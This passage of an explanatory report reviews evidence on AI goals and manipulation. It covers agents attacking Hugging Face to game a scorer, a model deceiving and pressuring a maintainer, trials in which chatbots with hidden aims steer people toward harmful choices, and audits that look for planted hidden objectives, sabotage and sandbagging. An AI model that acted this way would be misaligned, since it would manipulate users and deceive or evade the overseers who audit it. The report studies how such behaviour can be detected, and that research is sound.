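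Some of their objections don't apply to the 2026 incidents, because nobody wrote a story in which attacking Hugging Face or deceiving a maintainer was the convenient solution, and the people and companies affected were real. The incidents vary in how well they answer the other objections.

MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment provides the strongest evidence, because it compares models that differ in whether they cheated and whether they had permission. Its weakest result is the most quotable one, that a model described malicious goals when asked about them. The model may have been playing the role of a villain, so its attempted sabotage is better evidence than its answers. The GPT-6 Astra finding is also well supported as a claim about behavior, since it rests on matched tasks and a comparison with an earlier model, but any account of what the model was aiming at is still a guess.

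The exchange with the maintainer is an anecdote in Summerfield and colleagues' sense, and by itself it would prove little about Mythos 5. The count of 9 runs in 43 and the replays are better evidence that Mythos 5 was disposed to use deception and pressure when it was stuck on a task. But they don't support the claim that it wanted power over people, or that it would manipulate anyone without a task to complete.

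The Hugging Face attack involved far more agents, but it is closer to a single event than to 700 independent observations, because the participants read one another's messages and gave one another orders. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been exchanging messages for some time quickly joined in once the attack was under way. The agents' excited remarks about finding one another are poor evidence of loyalty or fellow feeling.

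A simpler explanation like Terrace's is possible here too. METR found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and just hoped to find something useful. They may have been trying everything within reach until something worked, as Nim did with signs. They would still have been searching for a passing score, but without a detailed plan. This explanation fits less well with the agents' specific and mistaken theory of the scorer, which shaped their projects over several days.

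A controlled rerun could test this. Researchers could give new copies of the agents the same impossible tasks in a sealed environment and truthfully tell half of them that the flag alone would earn full marks. Those agents should then largely stop searching for information about the scorer. If they kept searching, the agents must have had some other goal. METR could not run this test because OpenAI had deactivated the research model and METR had no way to query it.

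## Measuring manipulation in experiments with people

The 2026 incidents provide little evidence about how easily a model can change a person's mind. The agents that attacked Hugging Face mostly tried to fool automatic checks, and Claude Mythos 5 failed to persuade the maintainer it pressured. Researchers measure a model's influence directly by giving it a hidden aim, letting people talk to it, and comparing what those people believe and choose before and after the conversation.

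In such trials, models have often changed people's views substantially in a single conversation, and in one trial most people still called the manipulative adviser helpful. But the researchers gave the models their goals, and most trials did not follow participants after the conversation. The trials are good evidence of what a model can do to people, but they provide little evidence about whether training would lead a model to try it.

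### Gemini 3 Pro in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could manipulate people, meaning bypass or weaken their reasoning. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a question such as whether the police should use live facial recognition, how to divide a hypothetical $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, or which of two invented supplements to prefer.

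Akbulut and colleagues randomly split the participants into three groups of similar size:

- One group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Another group chatted with a model that had a hidden goal but no instructions to use those tactics. Its instructions told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
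- The rest read information cards that favored one side.

Everyone marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after. If a person started out opposed to the model's goal, crossing the midpoint counted as a flip. If they were neutral or already agreed, their view counted as strengthened when it moved at least halfway to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

Participants could also give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group or try a supplement, or stake an extra payment on their investment strategy. They learned only afterward that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious. The table gives the share of participants who changed or paid, calculated from the study's counts.

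| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy view flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy view strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Donated to a campaign | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Investment choice flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Investment choice strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Staked the extra payment | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Supplement preference flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
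| Supplement preference strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Paid for a supplement trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model had the most influence in finance, where it also affected what people did with their money. In public policy it changed views, but the difference in donations was small enough to be due to chance. In health, only the model told to manipulate reversed more preferences than the cards did. The model given only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences.

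The weak results in health may be partly due to the cards, which changed more minds than those in the other two domains. Akbulut and colleagues presented the health cards as reviews from a focus group. People also found the model less helpful and more repetitive when it discussed health, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards.

The design's main weakness is that no participants talked to an honest chatbot with no side to promote. The comparison with cards therefore combines the effect of manipulation with the effect of having a conversation at all. Talking through two funds, for example, may help people understand them. Akbulut and colleagues accept this and call what they measured "persuasive efficacy", since ordinary persuasion contributes to it too.

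Results also varied by country. People in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while people in the UK and the US differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In health and public policy, people in India were more likely to pay or to take another step, such as signing a petition, although fewer strengthened their views. However, these comparisons pool the people who talked to the model with those who read cards, and the policies and some of the funds differed by country. The comparisons therefore show that populations respond differently to the whole task, but they don't show that Gemini manipulates one population more effectively than another.

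### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

Akbulut and colleagues also counted how often the model used eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, disparaging an outside group, casting doubt on the person's own perception, and casting doubt on the people and institutions around them. They used a language model to check every reply in the public policy chats. It flagged at least one tactic in 30.3 percent of replies from the model told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent from the model given only a goal.

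The first model used these tactics more than three times as often, but the share of policy views it flipped was only about 3 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two models also got the same share of people to donate.

One possible reason is that some tactics backfire. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on people's sources of information. But these are only correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of tests they ran. The model could also have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting.

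The counts are rough. The judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples but only 57 percent on difficult ones. On a small sample of the difficult ones, it agreed with experts only slightly more often than chance would predict. Such errors could hide a link between particular tactics and success, but they can't explain why the two models did equally well on policy, because the difference in their instructions didn't depend on the judge.

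In health, the model with manipulative instructions flipped 55 percent of preferences, compared with 41 percent for the model without them. Nobody counted tactics there, so it is unclear what caused the gap. Still, a developer who trained a model to stop using fear and guilt could not assume it had become less influential, and would have to test its effect on people separately.

Replacing people with simulated participants would make such tests cheaper, but it changes the model's behavior. With simulated participants, the model used manipulative tactics in 64.5 percent of its replies when told to manipulate and 22.3 percent when given only a goal, in both cases more than twice the rate with real people. When Akbulut and colleagues told the model simply to help the simulated participant decide, it used them in 1.9 percent of replies.

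### Hidden aims compared with a neutral adviser

A smaller trial compared manipulative chatbots with a neutral one. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to imagine themselves in everyday situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful purchase could be a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the buyer's budget, or one with a low price but endless fees.

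People rated the options, talked to an adviser based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser was neutral. Another had a hidden aim. It was told it would earn 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. The points existed only in the instructions, and nobody used them to train the model.

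| Share of decisions or people | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, finance | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the good option, finance | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the good option, emotional problems | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |
| Found the adviser helpful, finance | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
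| Found the adviser helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

The finance figures in the paper's abstract are slightly different (35.8 percent for the neutral adviser and 62.3 percent for the one with a hidden aim), but the effect is still large.

A later version of the abstract reports odds ratios of 5.24 to 7.96. An odds ratio divides the odds of an event in one group by the odds in another, where the odds are p / (1 − p). For emotional problems, the percentages in the table give

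(0.423 / 0.577) / (0.128 / 0.872) ≈ 5.0

For finance they give about 4, or about 3 with the figures in the original abstract, so the later ratios probably come from a different statistical analysis. The odds ratio of 5 in this example also means that a little more than three times as many people chose badly, not five times as many, because the share of harmful switches rose from 12.8 to 42.3 percent.

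The list of tactics didn't lead to more harmful choices, but it may have made the adviser's hidden motive easier to notice. In finance, 28.9 percent of people who talked to the adviser with tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13.2 percent for the adviser with only the aim. For emotional problems, fewer than 10 percent did so with either adviser. Sabour and colleagues hadn't asked about hidden motives, so more people may have noticed signs of one without mentioning them.

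The trial probably overstates how easily people would be manipulated outside a laboratory. Nobody risked their own money or friendships, and the products had no names, so people had little to rely on besides the adviser. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, some of whom might have been easier to influence.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested whether people resist manipulation better when they can see it. People talked to an agent with a hidden aim, and some of them saw warnings that pointed out its manipulative tactics during the conversation. On a 100-point scale, people's beliefs moved an average of 15.3 points toward the agent's goal without warnings and 3.3 points with them.

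This suggests that much of the agent's influence depended on people not recognizing what it was doing. But the warnings may also have made people suspicious of everything the agent told them, including what was true. Researchers could separate the two effects by attaching similar warnings to an honest agent's replies and checking whether people also ignored good advice.

### Whether tailoring adds persuasive power

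The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) summarizes two years of research, with dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. It reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

Most of those participants probably came from one project on political opinions, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. The project involved nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 conversations, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*. The data from all those participants are therefore mainly evidence about persuasion on British politics, and much less about manipulation in people's private lives.

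That project compared 19 models. The AI Security Institute reports that a model's persuasiveness depended more on how developers trained and prompted it than on its size or whether it tailored its arguments to the individual. Models mostly persuaded people by giving them a lot of facts and evidence, but the more persuasive models were also less accurate. This is hard to classify as either rational persuasion or manipulation, because the model offers reasons but nobody can check dozens of claims during a short chat.

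Other evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that tailoring is decisive, and cites an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which the odds of persuasion were 81.2 percent higher for GPT-4 with personal information than for human debaters without it. That figure combines the effect of tailoring with any general advantage GPT-4 had over human debaters.

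*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly used personalization. Some studies ask people how persuasive a message seems, while others measure whether people change their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats these as separate outcomes, because experiments have changed how much people trusted a chatbot without consistently changing their donation decisions.

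*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) measured donations and found that tailored appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. In both studies, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person raised less than generic ones. The value of tailoring therefore depends on how often the model classifies people correctly. For example, if a correct match raised $1 more than a generic appeal and a mismatch raised $2 less, tailoring would raise more overall only if the model was right more than two thirds of the time.

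On this evidence, giving a model a person's profile makes it modestly more persuasive at best. But chatbots adapt to what people tell them even without a profile, and most of these experiments don't measure the effect of that. They also test whether tailoring makes an argument more convincing, whereas the models trained on simulated approval used information about users to decide whom to treat harmfully. Weak results for tailored arguments are therefore no reason to think that this kind of targeting would fail.

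### The aim came from the instructions

Google DeepMind (2026) explicitly prompted the model to manipulate people in order to simulate misuse. Sabour and colleagues also wrote the hidden aims into their advisers' instructions, and researchers in the political experiments told models to persuade. This is the right way to test for misuse, because a scammer or a dishonest company would write similar instructions. But it doesn't test whether a model would acquire such an aim from training, which is the main question about unintended goals.

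The trials still provide some evidence that a model which acquired such an aim in training might need no further training in how to manipulate people. Gemini used manipulative tactics in nearly 9 percent of replies when it had only a goal and instructions not to deceive, and Sabour and colleagues' adviser was effective without a list of tactics. However, an aim learned from ratings could be weaker than one stated clearly in a prompt, or appear only with certain users.

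An AI system can also change people when nobody has given it that aim. *How human-AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) describes a series of experiments with 1,401 people in which interacting with biased AI systems made people's own judgments more biased. They often didn't realize how much the system had influenced them. An investigator would have to rule out such side effects before attributing a change in people to the system's training.

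Most of the trials also don't show whether the changes last. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of conversations with a hidden aim involving 1,035 people, measured beliefs only right after the conversations. It notes that the changes could be lasting revisions or temporary compliance.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a four-week randomized trial that varied the strength of a model's relationship-seeking behavior by adjusting its internal activations. Users' attachment was strongest when this behavior was moderate. Anna Gausen of the AI Security Institute adds that people sought more AI companionship over time while enjoying it less (Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*). Gausen argues that training on short-term preferences may favor features that seem appealing at first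 but harm users later.

The distinction between wanting and enjoying affects what training would reward. A model that led people to come back more often but rate each conversation lower would gain reward if it were trained on return visits, but lose reward if trained on ratings.

### A trial of lasting preference change

To test whether training on approval produces lasting changes in what people want, researchers would have to vary the training and keep the instructions the same. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* does part of this by comparing how much models from different stages of training change people's political attitudes. But every model receives the participant's profile and writes tailored political messages, so the trial measures persuasive skill, not what a model does when nobody asks it to persuade.

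A fuller trial could use the job-application assistant. Researchers would train three versions of the same model, with identical instructions to help people write good letters:

- a version rewarded for letter quality, as judged by recruiters
- a version rewarded for the user's rating of each session, with no credit for later ratings
- a version rewarded for the sum of a user's ratings over several weeks

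Researchers would have to train the third version with real people who return many times, because simulated users change only in the ways their designers programmed. They would also need several training runs of each version. With only one run of each, a difference between two models could come from chance in training rather than from the reward.

People who had played no part in the training would then each use a randomly assigned version for a month without knowing which one. A fourth group would write letters without an assistant, to show how people's preferences develop on their own.

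Before the month, at the end of it, and two months after losing access, everyone would rate the same kinds of letters and feedback. They would also choose either a blunt or a flattering reviewer for a real application. These choices should take place outside the chat, so that the assistant can't influence them at the time. The measure of preference shift for each version would be

shift = (change among its users) − (change among people without an assistant)

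Suppose people initially rate blunt, useful feedback at 7 out of 10. Three months later, those who used the third version rate it at 5.5, and those without an assistant rate it at 6.8. The shift is −1.5 − (−0.2) = −1.3 points.

If both versions trained on ratings shifted people's preferences equally, the shift would probably be a side effect of pleasing replies. If the third version shifted them more, that would suggest that credit for later ratings had taught the model to change its users. The evidence for this would be stronger if the users whose tastes changed most also gave the highest ratings, and if recruiters found those users' letters no better.

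The trial would also have to distinguish manipulation from learning. People's approval afterward wouldn't be enough to tell them apart, as Bob's case showed. Researchers could ask people at the start which changes they would welcome. Later, they could show people how the assistant had responded to their drafts and check whether their preferences moved back.

The effects would probably be small. Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment with a sycophantic assistant found differences of about 0.2 standard deviations. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

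n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. For *d* = 0.2 this is 392 per group, or 1,568 in all. If 30 percent dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,240, and more still if training runs of the same version differed much from one another.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that sharing feelings with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time, but participants were asked right after the conversation. To look for longer-lasting effects, the researchers worked with OpenAI on a study that randomly assigned people to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations with an AI every day for a month. A company that can run such a study could also compare differently trained models. It would have to limit the trial to mild preferences and stop if people came to harm, so even a clear result would not show how the same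 training affects people in a crisis.

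## Looking for goals and user models inside a network

Even a successful trial of the job-application assistant would not show whether it was aiming to change its users or just had habits that changed them. Researchers therefore also look inside networks for signs of a model's goals and of how it represents the user.

Researchers have had more success finding user models than goals. Probes can read some of a chatbot's assumptions about its user, and altering those assumptions changes the chatbot's answers. Audits have also uncovered hidden objectives, but mostly ones that researchers had planted.

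### What behavior leaves open

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculated how well an observer who has watched an agent in one environment can predict what it will do in another. They generously assumed that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the first environment, that it always chooses what it thinks is best, and that the observer knows the agent's goal.

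In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment A works for 40 percent of patients and treatment B for 60 percent. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. At least two world models fit all the training data.

| Situation | Treatment A works | Treatment B works |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
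| Fixed blood pressure, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Fixed blood pressure, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit because unobserved factors, such as a patient's fitness, affect blood pressure as well as recovery. Their predictions differ only when a drug sets the blood pressure. An AI with the first model would prescribe B to the new patients and an AI with the second would prescribe A, although the two would have behaved identically in training.

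The observer can conclude from the training data only that the AI's estimate of B's advantage over A lies between −0.4 and 0.8. If the AI knows that blood pressure will work differently but doesn't know how, the range widens to between −1 and 1, regardless of the data.

Prediction is even harder when the AI's goal is unknown. Suppose the AI has learned its own notion of health instead of the intended one. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, they can't rule anything out from the AI's behavior in training. If at least 90 percent of the patients who are healthy by the intended measure are also healthy by the AI's, the range is −0.64 to 0.82.

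Watching the agent in more environments narrows these ranges, as moving the coin did for the CoinRun agent. But nobody can test an agent in every environment, and some of the most informative ones, such as one where the agent could really seize control of its reward, would be dangerous to create.

### A maze with a useless key

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal and colleagues combined behavioral tests with probes. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The model did equally well when they rotated or mirrored the maze or swapped the start and the goal, so it wasn't relying on a habit like always going right.

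In some mazes the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it always did. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still collected the key in 17 of 100 runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves took it toward the key. Even random wrong moves would have approached the key about half the time, because every step in a grid leads either toward or away from a given square. The distraction was also mild, since about 97 percent of all moves were correct. When two routes were equally short and only one had a key on it, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time.

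Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the association competed with the goal in its instructions. But the instructions also explained what the key symbol meant, so the model may sometimes have inferred that it needed the key.

Researchers trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square of a maze held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. The best probes were right for roughly 70 percent of squares and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. The researchers then worked out which moves would have been best if the map decoded by the probes were accurate. Of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58 percent were right on this map.

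The probes show that many of the model's mistakes may have come from a poor map rather than a different goal, which researchers could not have learned from a record of its moves alone. The true share of mistakes caused by a poor map is probably lower than 58 percent, because an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first five right in 7.3 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, since real routes often continue in the same direction for several steps, but the result suggests that the model had at least a rough plan before it wrote out its reasoning. After the reasoning, the next move was easier to decode and the map was harder to decode.

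The probes can't show that the model used these maps and plans. Altering the decoded plan in the Sokoban player changed its route, but when Arghal and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activations with ones from mazes where the agent or the goal was elsewhere, its moves changed only if they replaced every layer at once. The probes also don't explain the model's attraction to keys, because they had no category for them. A useful next test would check whether the decoded map marks the key's square as a goal, and whether removing that mark makes the model ignore the key.

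### An objective that researchers planted

A search for hidden goals is easier to judge if someone already knows what the goal is. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective, which was to exploit flaws in reward models.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the planting with Llama 3.3 70B. They followed the same three stages, with a simpler training method in the second:

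- They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a liking for replies that end with film recommendations.
- They trained it to prefer replies that exploited these quirks, but left five of the quirks out.
- They trained it not to reveal what it was doing. This fitted the objective, because one supposed quirk was that reward models gave very low scores to replies admitting such flaws.

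The model also learned to exploit the five quirks it had only read about, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring replies didn't generalize this way, so the training method can affect whether a model learns a list of habits or a broader objective.

After the third stage, the model almost never revealed the objective, even when the questioner already knew it. Anthropic had also tried two other methods on its original model. When that model wrote the user's side of a conversation, it revealed information about the quirks in 1.2 percent of samples. When it completed sentences that described the assistant from outside, it did so in 11.4 percent. Neither method worked in the replication.

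The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into simpler features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. One feature became active when the model recommended films, added needless decimal places or urged people to vote, and also when it read the documents about the quirks. A single feature shared by such different behaviors is evidence of a common mechanism. But in the original Llama, the same feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, and the researchers, who knew what they were looking for, aren't sure that finding it would have helped a team that didn't.

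Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI investigators that repeated the original exercise. A single investigator found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and often failed because it settled on an early guess. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. These successes required tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data, and outside investigators seldom have either kind of access. The AI investigators may also do worse on an unfamiliar model, because Anthropic developed them on this same exercise.

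### Audits of many models

AuditBench tests auditing tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues taught each behavior to some models with documents that described it and to others with conversations that demonstrated it. They then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train each model not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. An examination succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was correct.

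| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Altering activations to make the model more honest hurt the investigation because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a 59 percent success rate on the same benchmark for a method that trains models to describe their learned behavior. In its comparison, the best method that examined internals directly reached 44 percent.

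Success depended heavily on how the behavior was planted. The average success rate across all the tools was 51.3 percent for models taught with documents and the weaker concealment training, but 22.2 percent for those taught with demonstrations and the stronger concealment training. For the harder group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A goal that emerges by accident would probably be more like the behaviors in the harder group, because no documents would describe it. It might be even harder to find, because narrow training of this kind leaves unusually clear traces in a network, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note.

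Two of the planted behaviors are relevant to concerns about manipulation. Some models tried to make users emotionally attached to them, and the investigator reliably discovered this just by chatting with them. Others gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely discovered this by chatting, and no tool for examining the models' internals helped. But when it had the model write user messages, it succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts on models with the weaker concealment training. The model wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the model treated these people with how it treated others.

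The same trick might expose a model that targets vulnerable users, if those users wrote in a recognizable way in its training conversations. It would be less useful if the model learned about them from separate notes.

AuditBench's success rates don't show how often an investigator would accuse a harmless model, because every model in it had a hidden behavior. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included two harmless models alongside three they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A human auditor with reports from an AI auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The AI auditor's own summaries and average scores identified only one saboteur. It had recorded clear examples from the other two, but these were overlooked among thousands of transcripts. Averages would also hide the mistreatment of a small group of users.

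These saboteurs had no training in concealment. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) tested models that deliberately performed below their ability, and auditors who could only converse with the models could not reliably identify them. The auditors didn't use sparse autoencoders, and the researchers later disagreed about how much these would have helped.

### What chatbots assume about their users

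In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for a chatbot's assumptions about its users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They generated thousands of conversations with invented users and trained probes to predict these traits from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an older open model. On similar conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time. In a study with 19 people, most of them students or researchers, the probes predicted age, gender and education with 78 percent accuracy after six turns.

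Even when a probe's reading is wrong about the user, it can show how the chatbot represents them. One man saw that the probe classified him as a woman, and the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him.

Chen and colleagues also altered these assumptions by adding a direction to the activations while leaving the conversation unchanged. For each trait, they asked 30 questions and generated two answers to each, with the trait set to opposite values. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in at least 93 percent of cases. When the researchers set the user's status to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. After a participant who had asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary made the same change, the chatbot gave them an eight-day one.

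These interventions show that the representation affects the answers, but not that the chatbot was pursuing a goal concerning poorer users. It may simply have learned which answers usually go with which people.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, found that probes trained on artificial cues can do much worse on natural conversations. In three newer models, probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar statements, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Holmov and colleagues instead ask a model multiple-choice questions about a user it has talked to, then compress the activations from that conversation into 128 numbers, chosen so that a copy of the model that receives only these numbers gives the same answers. Probes that read the compressed numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68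 on natural conversations, partly because they had been trained on conversations of that kind.

The method covers traits more relevant to manipulation, including the user's emotional state, their trust in AI, and whether they want the truth or confirmation. Changing a model's beliefs about a user's intentions also affected which requests it refused. But the edits were imprecise. In Llama-3.1-8B, they changed the intended belief in 78 percent of tests, and they changed each unrelated belief in 37 percent of tests on average.

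Other methods put a model's assumptions into ordinary language. On the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for interpretability research, researchers describe a system that translates Claude's activations into text, which can include traits of the user such as gender. This text could reveal assumptions that nobody had thought to probe for.

### Checking how a model treats vulnerable users

Behavioral studies show that models can serve some people worse than others. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were less accurate and truthful with users described as less educated or less fluent in English. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), the same advice was rated 5 out of 7 for safety when judged without any information about the user, but 3 when judged for a highly vulnerable user. Neither result shows whether a model had recognized that the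 person was vulnerable.

Probes combined with edits could help to distinguish the possible explanations.

| Does the model represent the user as vulnerable? | Does removing that belief make its advice safer? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | There is no belief to remove | It missed the signs, or responded to some other cue |
| Yes | No | It registered the vulnerability, but its advice didn't depend on it |
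| Yes | Yes | It gives worse advice because it takes the user to be vulnerable |

A probe for vulnerability could miss the targeting completely if a model relied on another cue, such as the favorite color in one of Williams and colleagues' experiments.

Probes would also help auditors decide which conversations to read. In the earlier example of 1 vulnerable user in 300, auditors who read 100 random conversations would miss the problem about 74 percent of the time. If they instead read 100 conversations flagged by a probe that correctly classifies 95 percent of vulnerable users and 95 percent of other users, about 6 percent of the flagged users would be vulnerable, and auditors would miss the problem only 0.4 percent of the time. With a probe that is right 80 percent of the time, which may be more realistic for natural conversations, they would miss it about 30 percent of the time.

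*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organization Transluce, comes closest of these studies to such a check. The researchers trained decoders that read a model's beliefs about its user from its activations, and describe a case where a model inferred that a user was paranoid and then reinforced the user's unfounded fears. The decoders did better than asking the model directly and predicted how its behavior would change when the researchers edited its internals. Applying them to Williams and colleagues' models before and after training on approval could show whether that training created a link between vulnerability and harmful advice.

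Auditors would have to hide from the model that they are auditors. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found that several advanced models, including Claude Sonnet 5, can behave differently when they infer that the user is a well-known AI researcher. For instance, they may be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. A researcher who tests a model from a work account may therefore see different behavior than a vulnerable user would.

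None of these checks would distinguish a fixed habit of encouraging anyone who seems dependent from an attempt to win that person's approval. Researchers could look for an internal prediction of how the user will react to each possible reply, then alter that prediction while leaving the model's representation of the user unchanged. If the altered prediction is that the user will welcome honest advice, a model seeking approval should switch to giving it, whereas a model with a fixed habit should keep encouraging the user.
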